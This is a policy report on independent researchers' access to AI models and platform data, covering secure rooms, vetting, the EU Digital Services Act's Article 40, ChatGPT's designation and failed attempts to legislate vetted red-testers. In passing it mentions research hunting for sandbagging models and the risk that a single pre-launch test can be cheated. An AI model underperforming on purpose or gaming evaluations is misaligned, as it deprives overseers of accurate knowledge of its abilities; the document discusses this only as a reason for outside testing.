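**Secure research rooms** suit documents and training records. A researcher could read them on the company's premises or at a public body, using a computer that cannot send anything out. Other industries routinely use such rooms, along with escorts and personnel checks. The rooms work less well for a year-long experiment, or for a researcher in Nairobi who would have to fly to San Francisco. Public bodies could reduce travel by running rooms in several countries, but companies would then have to trust more sites.

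Company-hosted tools address concerns about theft better than a room of copied files would, because the weights stay on the company's computers. The tools could still give researchers the few kinds of access that proved most useful in experiments, such as access to one hidden layer or permission to fine-tune. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model the riskiest kind of access overall, partly because a change can affect every later user. A company can keep a researcher's changes from reaching other users by having her fine-tune a separate copy on the company's computers and deleting it when she finishes.

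Logs that a company keeps to catch misuse also reveal what a researcher is testing, so the company could correct only the answers she tests. The European Commission can have companies switch off such logging during its own evaluations. For academics, an independent body could hold the logs and open them only after a security alert. Companies would also need staff to run the tools, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough people with the right experience.

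**Privacy-preserving computation** could solve the problem of the logs by hiding each side's secrets from the other, as it did in the small secure-enclave trial with GPT-2. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient before they can work reliably on large computations, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once. An enclave that runs only approved code suits a planned comparison of two groups, but is less suited to research whose methods change along the way. The team that spent 160 hours looking for sandbagging models had to keep changing its approach, and would have needed repeated approval in such an enclave.

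**Tiered vetting** applies stricter checks to more dangerous kinds of access. Kembery and Reed want companies to assess each combination of access type and user group, including the group's skills, time and resources. Where the evidence is unclear, they suggest a trial period through a closely monitored API. They also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. A regulator could use the same method, requiring almost nothing of a researcher who needs only a stable version of a public model, but institutional backing, training and a security inspection before anyone tests a model without safeguards.

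The burden of vetting falls mostly on people outside institutions, such as Reid Southen, whose copyright tests of Midjourney posed little security risk. Vetting also does not prevent accidents like AISI's, in which nobody doubted the testers' honesty.

Delaying publication makes sense when a researcher finds a way to defeat a model's safeguards. For dangerous abilities, Hurel and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. A delay makes much less sense for a finding that a health chatbot sends people with emergencies to the wrong place, because patients need the warning immediately. A law could therefore allow a delay only for details that would help someone cause harm, and let the researcher publish the rest.

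Hurel and colleagues also propose that contracts require evaluators to destroy data after a project. Destroying the data protects secrets but prevents anyone from checking the analysis later. An independent archive could keep a sealed copy for people who want to repeat the work.

**Penalties** can include loss of access, fines, and prosecution for deliberate theft. They can deter a dishonest researcher but cannot retrieve stolen weights, and they have little effect on a foreign intelligence service that steals a researcher's login. Severe penalties may also frighten universities with small legal teams into refusing projects. Some career restrictions would also discourage research. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. That is reasonable for a professional auditor, but a doctoral student who could not work for an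 AI company after her project might choose another subject.

The law could reserve the heaviest penalties for deliberate copying or misuse and treat accidents leniently if the researcher reports them quickly. AISI published an account of its accident a week after discovering it, then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI added live monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work about two months later. A university that expected a ruinous fine for the same mistake would have a strong reason not to report it.

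## How the European right to platform data works and what it reaches in ChatGPT

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules on non-public data took full effect on 29 October 2025. Universities in Europe are already learning that using this right can require a lot of paperwork and security. Article 40 is the closest working example of a right to examine AI models, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT within its scope.

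### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, ask the company for it directly. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study a "systemic risk". These risks include discrimination and harm to elections, public health or mental well-being.

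Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as what a service showed each user or how a new feature performed in tests. To get it, a researcher must also belong to a research organisation and promise to make her results available to the public free of charge. She applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, a public authority that each member state appoints. If the coordinator approves her application, it requests the data from the company on her behalf, according to the *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán handles most applications because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

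The Commission has stepped in because companies have handled requests for public data poorly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its treatment of researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, X had rejected applicants from outside the EU on data protection grounds, although paragraph 12 sets no residence requirement. The Commission also reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over access to public data, and it accepted binding commitments from AliExpress.

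### From application to delivery

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications under paragraph 4. The applicants, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that were public but hard to collect, and for non-public material such as reports of harmful content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

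*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires applicants to prove their affiliation, declare their independence, disclose their funding, describe the data they want and explain why they need it. They must also identify the risks to privacy and security and say how they will reduce them.

The team applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025. The coordinator there gave only a non-binding opinion, because the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For TikTok, that is Coimisiún na Meán, which refused the application on 19 February 2026.

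The application failed on five of the seven criteria. The applicants had not proved that they were researchers, partly because they had sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. They had also said too little about their independence, their security, the data and periods they needed, and how they would publish without exposing personal data. They had prepared the application to the same standards as their successful grant proposals, and two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They concluded that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer need to be involved from the start.

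If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" stating which data the company must provide, by when and under what conditions. The coordinator can have the company either send the data to the researchers or keep it in a secure environment. The operator of that environment must provide enough computing power for the project. The coordinator also publishes an overview of each request.

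The company can object only that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose another way to provide access. The coordinator then considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions in the request already prevent it. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial interests can justify stricter conditions but are not an automatic reason to refuse.

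| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Object to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the objection | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Reach an agreement | Everyone in the mediation | 40 working days |

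A company that used every step could therefore make a researcher wait about 33 weeks after she applied, even if the coordinator met all its deadlines. The company pays for mediation, and the coordinator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

The company must supply documentation that explains the data, and it cannot restrict which analytical tools researchers use. In Ireland, the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) also makes access a duty under national law. But the company can go to court, and the law firm Matheson, in its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, advises companies to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives if they think the researcher is entitled to no data at all.

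### Forty-nine applications and no data

In a survey that Coimisiún na Meán published in September 2025, 103 researchers expected to make 602 requests under the new right in its first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media companies, and some concerned AI features.

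No researcher had obtained any data by then, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a September talk that coordinators had still approved no applications, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. So almost a year after the start, no company had yet had to object to a request, and no court had ruled on whether an objection was justified.

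Part of the delay comes from how much proof applicants must provide. Coordinators often ask them several rounds of questions, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 74% of researchers said they had legal or contractual support at work, so about a quarter may have had none. People who answer such a survey are also probably better prepared than most.

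The Weizenbaum Institute notes that researchers also have to ask for records they have never seen. Companies must publish data catalogues, but Weller called these superficial. Researchers may still request data that a catalogue leaves out if they correctly guess that it exists.

### What happened to the AI Overviews question

One of the first applications concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, feared that people would read the summaries and stop visiting news sites, which need visitors to survive. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that AlgorithmWatch asked Google, through the German coordinator, how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary.

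AlgorithmWatch also found in September 2025 that it could easily get Google's AI Overviews about German politics, although Google said it would not show them for political topics. Several contained the false claim that Olaf Scholz was still chancellor. Overviews on German politics later became rarer, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint from AlgorithmWatch and others or had changed the product for another reason.

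Weller said on 16 September that coordinators had approved nobody. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) therefore seems premature in stating on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher. AlgorithmWatch first filed a request under paragraph 4 in February 2024, on the use of chatbots before the European elections, then waited 20 months for the detailed rules.

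Other researchers published an answer first. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without measurably improving users' ratings of the search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, to examine when the summaries appear, how good their sources are and whether those sources support the summaries' claims.

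These studies weaken the argument that outsiders can learn nothing useful about an AI product without a legal right to data. But a crawler does not show what people read and clicked, and Google's records could show whether the loss of visitors differs between countries or between large and small publishers. The new study also came too late for a US case. In September 2025 a judge declined to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products, citing a lack of evidence. Competition authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India can still use the study.

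### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The Digital Services Act has no category for chatbots. It defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and "returns results in any format". The last phrase helped the case for including ChatGPT in this definition, because ChatGPT searches the web for some questions and writes an answer with links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that such a service functions as a search engine even though it does not return a ranked list of pages.

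ChatGPT is well above the threshold by OpenAI's own figures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). By the time of the designation, the figure was 159.1 million, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but far less than Google Search (364 million). Claude and Google's separate Gemini app were not on the list, so the right covers them only if the Commission designates them or if a designated service uses their models.

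The extra duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to yearly independent audits and give researchers access under Article 40. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. The maximum fine under the AI Act for refusing the Commission access to a model is half that. OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on applications for ChatGPT's data.

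### The whole chatbot or only its search function

Most uses of ChatGPT do not require a web search. It can draft a letter or discuss a user's marriage using what the model learned in training. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but does not say whether researchers can request data about the parts that do not search the web.

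A narrow reading has some support. The 159.1 million users OpenAI reported, the figure that triggered the designation, are users of search. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite Snapchat as a precedent, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. On this reading, OpenAI would have to provide data about answers for which ChatGPT searched the web, but could refuse a request for data about ordinary chat.

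Supporters of a broader reading can rely on Article 34, which makes companies assess risks from a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be such a system. They add that even if it is not, the model's training and design matter to the risks of search because they affect how ChatGPT chooses and presents sources. The Commission said that the designation lets it investigate "any related system". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would have classified ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine.

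The choice between these readings would greatly affect research on mental health. If a teenager talked to ChatGPT about self-harm every night for a month and the chatbot searched the web only twice, the narrow reading would let a researcher obtain the two answers that used search but not the conversations around them. The answers would be almost meaningless without that context.

The broader argument seems strong for any system that helps produce search answers, including the model itself. It is weaker for conversations that never involve a search, because the legal category depends on searching. Coimisiún na Meán will probably have to decide first, when it receives an application that covers both, and the EU courts could make the final decision. Amazon and Zalando have already challenged their designations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’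 in the EU*.

### A request about election sources

Suppose a political scientist in Lyon wants to know how often ChatGPT cites unreliable websites when people ask about the April 2027 French presidential election. Her subject qualifies even under the narrow reading, because the Act counts effects on elections as a systemic risk.

A researcher can begin without special access by asking ChatGPT 500 questions and recording the sites it cites. This would show how it answers those questions, but other people may ask different ones or get different answers. Paragraph 12 would not help much because it covers what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and most conversations are visible only to the person who had them. On TikTok, by contrast, a researcher can study millions of public posts.

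She therefore applies under paragraph 4 for data on a random sample of 10,000 election-related answers for which ChatGPT searched the web. For each answer, she requests the sites it cited, their order, the date, the model version and a broad topic, such as "candidates" or "how to vote". She also requests the results of any tests in which OpenAI compared ways of choosing sources. The European Commission's regulation gives tests of new features as an example of data researchers can request.

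She should publish her list of unreliable sites, and explain how she chose them, before she sees any data. Otherwise OpenAI could reasonably say that she picked the list to get a striking result. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the 10,000 answers contain 40,000 citations, of which 800 (2%) lead to sites on her list. If those 800 are spread over 700 answers, then 7% of answers cite at least one unreliable site, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. She should report both figures, because they would give readers quite different impressions.

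The application could take so long that her findings come too late to warn voters. If she applies on 4 January 2027, the coordinator may not answer until late April, and OpenAI could then object. OpenAI might also have deleted some of the records by then, and could truthfully say it no longer had them. She should specify the period in her application and ask the coordinator to raise the issue with OpenAI early, although the regulation does not clearly require a company to keep data while an application for it is under review.

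OpenAI might also object that the data would reveal how it ranks sources. That objection would be weak for the list of cited sites, which users have already seen, but stronger for the test results. The coordinator could require her to study those results in a secure environment and publish only her conclusions.

### Protecting the people in the conversations

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to vote for a particular candidate may reveal a political opinion, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The researcher does not need every user's consent. She can rely on the public interest or on the rules for scientific research, and OpenAI can rely on its legal duty to comply with the request. Because their consent is not required, users depend heavily on the safeguards, and those who thought they were talking privately may be unhappy about this.

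The best safeguard in this case is to leave out the conversations. OpenAI could use software to find the election questions, then give the researcher only the cited sites and the other details she asked for, without account names or text. She could still count the unreliable citations.

But the software will make mistakes. It might miss questions in slang or in Arabic, and the people who ask them might see worse sources. To check, she would need to read perhaps 300 conversations, including some that the software had rejected. She should read them only in the secure environment, after OpenAI has removed names and contact details, and she should be able to export only totals. Even then, a user who mentions a rare illness and a small village may be identifiable. A rule against publishing figures for very small groups would reduce that danger, and penalties should deter her from trying to identify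 anyone.

Removing everything unusual from the data would protect people better but could ruin the research. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* describes a similar conflict over search data that Google must share with rival search engines after anonymising any personal data. A query that only one person has typed is more likely to identify that person than a common one such as "weather Lyon", but it may also show how a service handles unusual questions.

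A study of teenagers in distress would pose a much harder privacy problem, because deleting the personal details from their conversations would remove much of what the researcher wanted to study. Volunteers who donate their conversations would be a better source, though they might differ from other users.

OpenAI will probably need to do some privacy analysis anyway. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of data protection authorities, conclude that a company that finds systemic risks in its service will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. A coordinator could compare that assessment with the researcher's own.

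### Records, not experiments

| What a researcher might request | Likely outcome under Article 40 |
|---|---|
| Sites that ChatGPT cited after searching the web | Good prospects |
| Text of conversations that led to a search | Possible in a secure environment |
| Results of tests of new search features | Possible, with limits on publication |
| Conversations without a search | Disputed |
| Training data | Doubtful, unless she can link it closely to a risk of search |
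| Weights and hidden layers | Very unlikely |
| Models that OpenAI uses only internally | Outside the right |

The Act does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean only ready-made, anonymised statistics. The Commission's regulation supports a wider meaning, since its examples include individual users' histories and information about moderation systems. A model's weights are stored numbers, so a researcher could argue that they are data too.

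That argument would probably fail. The regulation's examples are all records of how a service works and how people use it, not copies of the system itself. Article 40(3) requires companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, but only to the coordinator or the Commission. If legislators had wanted researchers to examine those algorithms directly, they would probably have said so. OpenAI could also make a very strong security objection to releasing its weights.

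Researchers who study models often need to create new evidence, as in the Gemma experiment on race and the search for sandbagging models. A company that receives a request under Article 40 can object that the data does not exist, and the procedure does not require it to run a new experiment.

The right also does not cover unreleased models, because it applies to risks from a service that people in the EU use, and a model that runs only on OpenAI's own systems is not part of such a service. There may be an exception when OpenAI tests a new model on some ChatGPT users before a full launch, because the results would resemble the feature tests in the regulation's examples. A researcher could request these results but would probably receive them after the launch.

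### How good a precedent it is

Article 40 shows that a legislature can write a workable duty to open companies' data to independent researchers. European legislators decided who qualifies, which objections count and who settles disputes, without giving companies a veto. If the broad reading of ChatGPT's designation prevails, researchers in Europe may already have a legal way to get the usage logs they need, and campaigners there could concentrate on access to models.

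The European right to platform data has not yet been shown to produce knowledge. Opponents can fairly point out that 49 applications had led to no data by September 2026, while researchers without the right had published useful studies of AI Overviews. Supporters can answer that any new procedure starts slowly and that the first applicants had little guidance. That is a reasonable defence of the first year, but it would be much less convincing if there were still no data after three years.

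Some causes of delay would be worse for models. A media regulator can learn to judge whether a university will store TikTok data safely, but deciding whether to let someone fine-tune a frontier model takes rarer skills, and a mistake could do more harm. The AI Office would be better suited to this than Coimisiún na Meán, although it would have to handle the applications alongside its own evaluations.

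Article 40 also provides no evidence on whether vetted researchers would leak secrets or misuse the data they receive. Platforms told the Commission that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, although Weller pointed out that the platforms regularly sell such data. Nobody can test the platforms' claim until a coordinator approves an application and a company hands over the data.

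## Why legislatures have stopped short of a right for researchers

In October 2022, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which gave researchers a right to platform data. Fourteen months later, the same institutions agreed on the AI Act, which gave researchers no equivalent right. By then, two groups had asked for a right to examine AI models, and the Spanish government had proposed a public register of approved outside testers.

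### Two requests in 2023

Both EU lawmaking bodies had settled their positions on the AI Act by June 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted rules for AI systems with many possible uses. The Parliament wanted duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change to the draft. The Parliament expected independent experts to help evaluate the models, but neither position would have let researchers demand access to them.

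In September, academics and campaigners asked the negotiators to add such a right. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which came out of a workshop with the University of Amsterdam, called for a provision like Article 40 that would cover generative AI and serve civil-society groups as well as academics. The request was for data and did not mention weights or model internals.

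The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed that vetted researchers have a right to test models directly and to get early access to them. The institute argued that outside researchers have different incentives and expertise from developers, regulators and auditors, and that a single check before launch is too easy to cheat, as Volkswagen showed with cars that recognised an emissions test. It also called for legal protection for researchers who break terms of service during a good-faith audit, and suggested structured access to limit the risks to companies.

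### A register of approved testers

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2023 and led the talks for the member states. On 17 October it circulated a note, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which proposed that the AI Office vet experts in red teaming and list them in a register. Developers of the most capable models would have to let these "vetted red-testers" look for weaknesses before launch, and send the results to the Office. The same duty would apply to widely used systems, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million individual users. After launch, independent auditors or researchers would help the Office check compliance.

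The presidency modelled its proposal on a different part of the Digital Services Act, the scheme for "trusted flaggers". These are organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms. Developers would have picked their testers from the register, so a registered scientist who wanted to study GPT-4 would have had to wait for OpenAI to choose her. The proposal would have made outside testing compulsory, but a company could still have avoided choosing its harshest critics.

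*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint industry statement by the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, complained that the red-tester process was unclear, that the note had not dealt with business secrets, and that the new duties would cost money and delay products. Yet its counter-proposal kept the vetted red-testers for closed models and added checks by independent auditors after launch. It would have exempted developers from both requirements if they published their models and risk documentation.

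### How the red-testers disappeared

Under the Spanish presidency's revised plan of early November, the Commission would supervise foundation models and could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*. But Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes adversarial testing by "internal or qualified external red teams", so a developer could apparently have used its own staff for that testing.

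Then France and Germany turned against any binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early in response. An adviser to one German member of the Parliament said he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10% at most.

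On 18 November the two governments and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They wanted a code of conduct instead of rules, with penalties only after repeated breaches, because, they said, the risks lie in how people apply AI systems and not in the technology itself. If that were right, giving anyone special access to the underlying model would serve little purpose.

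The presidency's next compromise, dated 28 November, contained no register and no vetted red-testers. In that document, the Council of the European Union's second *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the presidency described its provisions for models as "only very limited obligations". Under the compromise, the Commission would select a scientific panel, and the AI Office could appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These clauses became Articles 68 and 92.

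| Text in 2023 | Outside testers | Who would choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June | Independent experts who help evaluate a model | Not specified |
| Presidency note, 17 October | Vetted red-testers | The developer, from the AI Office's register |
| | Auditors or researchers who check compliance | The AI Office |
| Presidency draft, early November | Internal or external red teams | The developer |
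| | Auditors or vetted red-teamers | The Commission |
| Presidency compromise, 28 November | A scientific panel and appointed experts | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The presidency explained at some length why it wanted central supervision, but it gave no reason for dropping the red-testers. They were dropped in the same few weeks as the revolt over foundation models, so that wider dispute was probably the reason. None of the published drafts confirms this.

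On 1 December, Stanford's centre for research on foundation models made a late attempt to restore outside testing. It proposed that developers of high-impact models give approved independent auditors "sufficient model access", with the AI Office deciding how much was sufficient (Stanford CRFM, 2023). It credited the idea to the Spanish position and said the whole proposal was a compromise, not its ideal law. By then, even sympathetic academics were asking for access for approved auditors rather than a right of their own.

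The negotiators reached a provisional deal on foundation models after a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that the deal was close to the Commission's attempt at a compromise between Spain and the three governments. The negotiators later let the Commission request access to source code, which the November text had not mentioned. This gave the Commission's experts deeper access but did not extend access to anyone else.

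One clause lets the panel of scientists ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer when the panel needs them for its work. The Commission may refuse, and researchers outside the panel cannot make such a request.

### The version in the Code of Practice

The compromise left many details to codes of practice, one of which restored a form of researcher access. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, developers of systemic-risk models should give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access after launch. This includes access to the model's written reasoning, if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for assessing applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, or delay publication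 by more than 30 working days except in unusual cases.

This substantial concession combines access with something close to a safe harbor. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The developer chooses the evaluators and need not provide this access for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. The clause is also meant for research on systemic risks, so a doctor who studies racial bias in medical advice might not qualify. As in other voluntary programmes, rejected applicants cannot appeal to any authority.

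### The 2026 amendments

The EU reopened the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay parts of it and make it cheaper to follow. When member governments and the Parliament reached a provisional agreement in May, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs praised it for "reducing recurring administrative costs", according to GDN Online.

The negotiations on revising the AI Act covered the AI Office's role. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a Council text that limited the Office's powers. CADE's *EU member states back compromise text revising parts of AI Act implementation* mentions clearer responsibilities for the Office and a new ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. Neither mentions access for researchers. Both are short summaries, so someone may have raised it without success, but Article 92 still leaves the choice of experts to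 the Commission. The revision was also meant to reduce paperwork, so it was a poor opportunity to add a new duty.

### Congress and the platform bill

The nearest American equivalent to Article 40 is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on access to social media data. Senators from both parties introduced a version in June 2023, but it expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. No version has become law.

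The bill would probably do little for research on AI models even if it passed. Its sponsors wrote it for services on which users see one another's posts, but most conversations with a chatbot are private. It might cover a chatbot's public replies on a social network, such as Grok's on X. Klyman and colleagues observed in 2024 that proposals to open platform data to researchers did not include generative AI platforms.

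Until then, officials in Washington had relied on companies' promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept this promise. Some who advised the government wanted officials to do more of the searching for flaws themselves. NTIA records a comment citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places its own team inside each major bank.

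Congress turned to frontier models in earnest in 2026. In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has more than 40 sections. The section titles cover licensed verification organisations, whistleblower protection and a national research resource, but none mentions researchers' access to models. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced a month later, has no provision for such access.

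The omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance, since Trahan sponsored a bill in 2022, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, that would have given certified researchers access to data from large platforms. She and Obernolte do not appear to have explained why their own bill gives researchers no access to AI models. They may have considered licensed verifiers an adequate substitute, but the bill covers only catastrophic risks, and platform researchers study many other harms.

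### California's report and California's law

After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for guidance. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treated third-party evaluation as one of the main ways to learn what companies do not disclose. It supported safe harbors to protect evaluators but did not call for a general right to inspect models.

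The legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September.

| | June 2025 report | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | More disclosure about safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report on new models |
| Outside evaluation | Encourages it | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
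| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection for certain employees |
| Outside researchers | Safe harbors | No safe harbor and no right of access |

A developer can therefore comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The law also started work on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The cluster could help academics who cannot afford to run experiments, but only on models they can already obtain.

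SB 53 protects a safety engineer at OpenAI from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state, but it does not protect a professor who finds the same risk by testing the product and loses her account for it. The law contains no explanation for this omission. The usual objections about secrecy do not explain it well either, because protecting her would have placed little burden on companies and the state's own experts had recommended it.

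*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes how the legislature divided responsibility. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what the companies say. The report defends this approach as a response to uncertainty, because legislating too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later legislation.

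That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but also for letting more people gather the evidence, since the state may not have enough specialists to check every claim. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". New York and Illinois have already adopted frameworks similar to California's.

### Britain and other countries

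In a 2024 comparison, Mozilla found that British and US policy documents included researcher access but did not make it compulsory, and that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for it. The comparison is two years old and covers only those three jurisdictions, so it does not rule out a newer bill elsewhere.

Britain has since taken a partial step with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. The power applies to services covered by the Online Safety Act, including social networks, search engines and some chatbots. Such regulations could in principle give researchers access to records of how people use those chatbots. Like Article 40, however, the power concerns information about a service, and it would be hard to extend it to experiments on a model's internals.

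### Reasons on the record

The best-documented reason for European reluctance is economic. France and Germany said they feared for their own AI companies, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change of course by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from those companies. However, the governments objected to binding rules on foundation models in general, and none of the accounts of their position shows that they considered and rejected researcher access.

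There is also good evidence that companies lobbied hard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) counted the meetings on AI that EU politicians and officials held that year. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of meetings with members of the Parliament, up from 56% in 2019–22, and for 86% of those with senior Commission officials. The group campaigns against corporate influence, and its figures don't measure what companies asked for or whether they got it. Google is on record as having lobbied on source code, and it seems to have lost, because the Act lets the Commission demand source code.

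Security and trade secrets come up repeatedly in the documents, but mostly as reasons to attach conditions to access. NTIA responded to the risks by recommending vetting and monitoring. The European AI Forum wanted clearer rules on business secrets but accepted vetted testers. These objections may have mattered more in private, and they are stronger against a right to inspect model weights than against the limited scheme Spain proposed.

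### Explanations that remain guesses

A legislature that creates a right for researchers has to pay someone to vet the applicants. This cost may well have deterred negotiators, but the Spanish presidency proposed funding the AI Office's extra staff through levies on the largest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar suggestion and pointed out that the European Medicines Agency gets about 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates. The EU also ended up with a vetting system, since the Commission must now check the independence of every expert it appoints.

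In the United States, a developer could claim that compulsory disclosure violates its constitutional right to free speech, as well as arguing that its secrets are its property. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Legislators may have had such cases in mind, but free speech concerns don't seem to fully explain why California's SB 53 gives researchers no right of access. The law makes developers publish statements about their safety practices, which seems more open to a free speech challenge than letting a vetted scientist run tests in private. It also omits a safe harbor, which would hardly raise the problem.

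**Competition with China.** Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would task the federal testing centre with ensuring "continued leadership" in AI and assessing foreign competitors' systems. The sponsors clearly care about this competition, but that does not prove it is why they left researchers out. The same draft would have imposed audits on American developers despite the competition.

The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, which gives roles to manufacturers, testing bodies and public inspectors but usually not to academics. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, deals with effects on society that outside researchers had studied for years. The AI Act's negotiators may also have assumed that the Digital Services Act would cover the most popular AI services. Under their November 2023 text, models built into very large platforms and search engines would fall under the Digital Services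 Act's rules on risk, but the text did not mention researchers. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT under that act until almost three years later.

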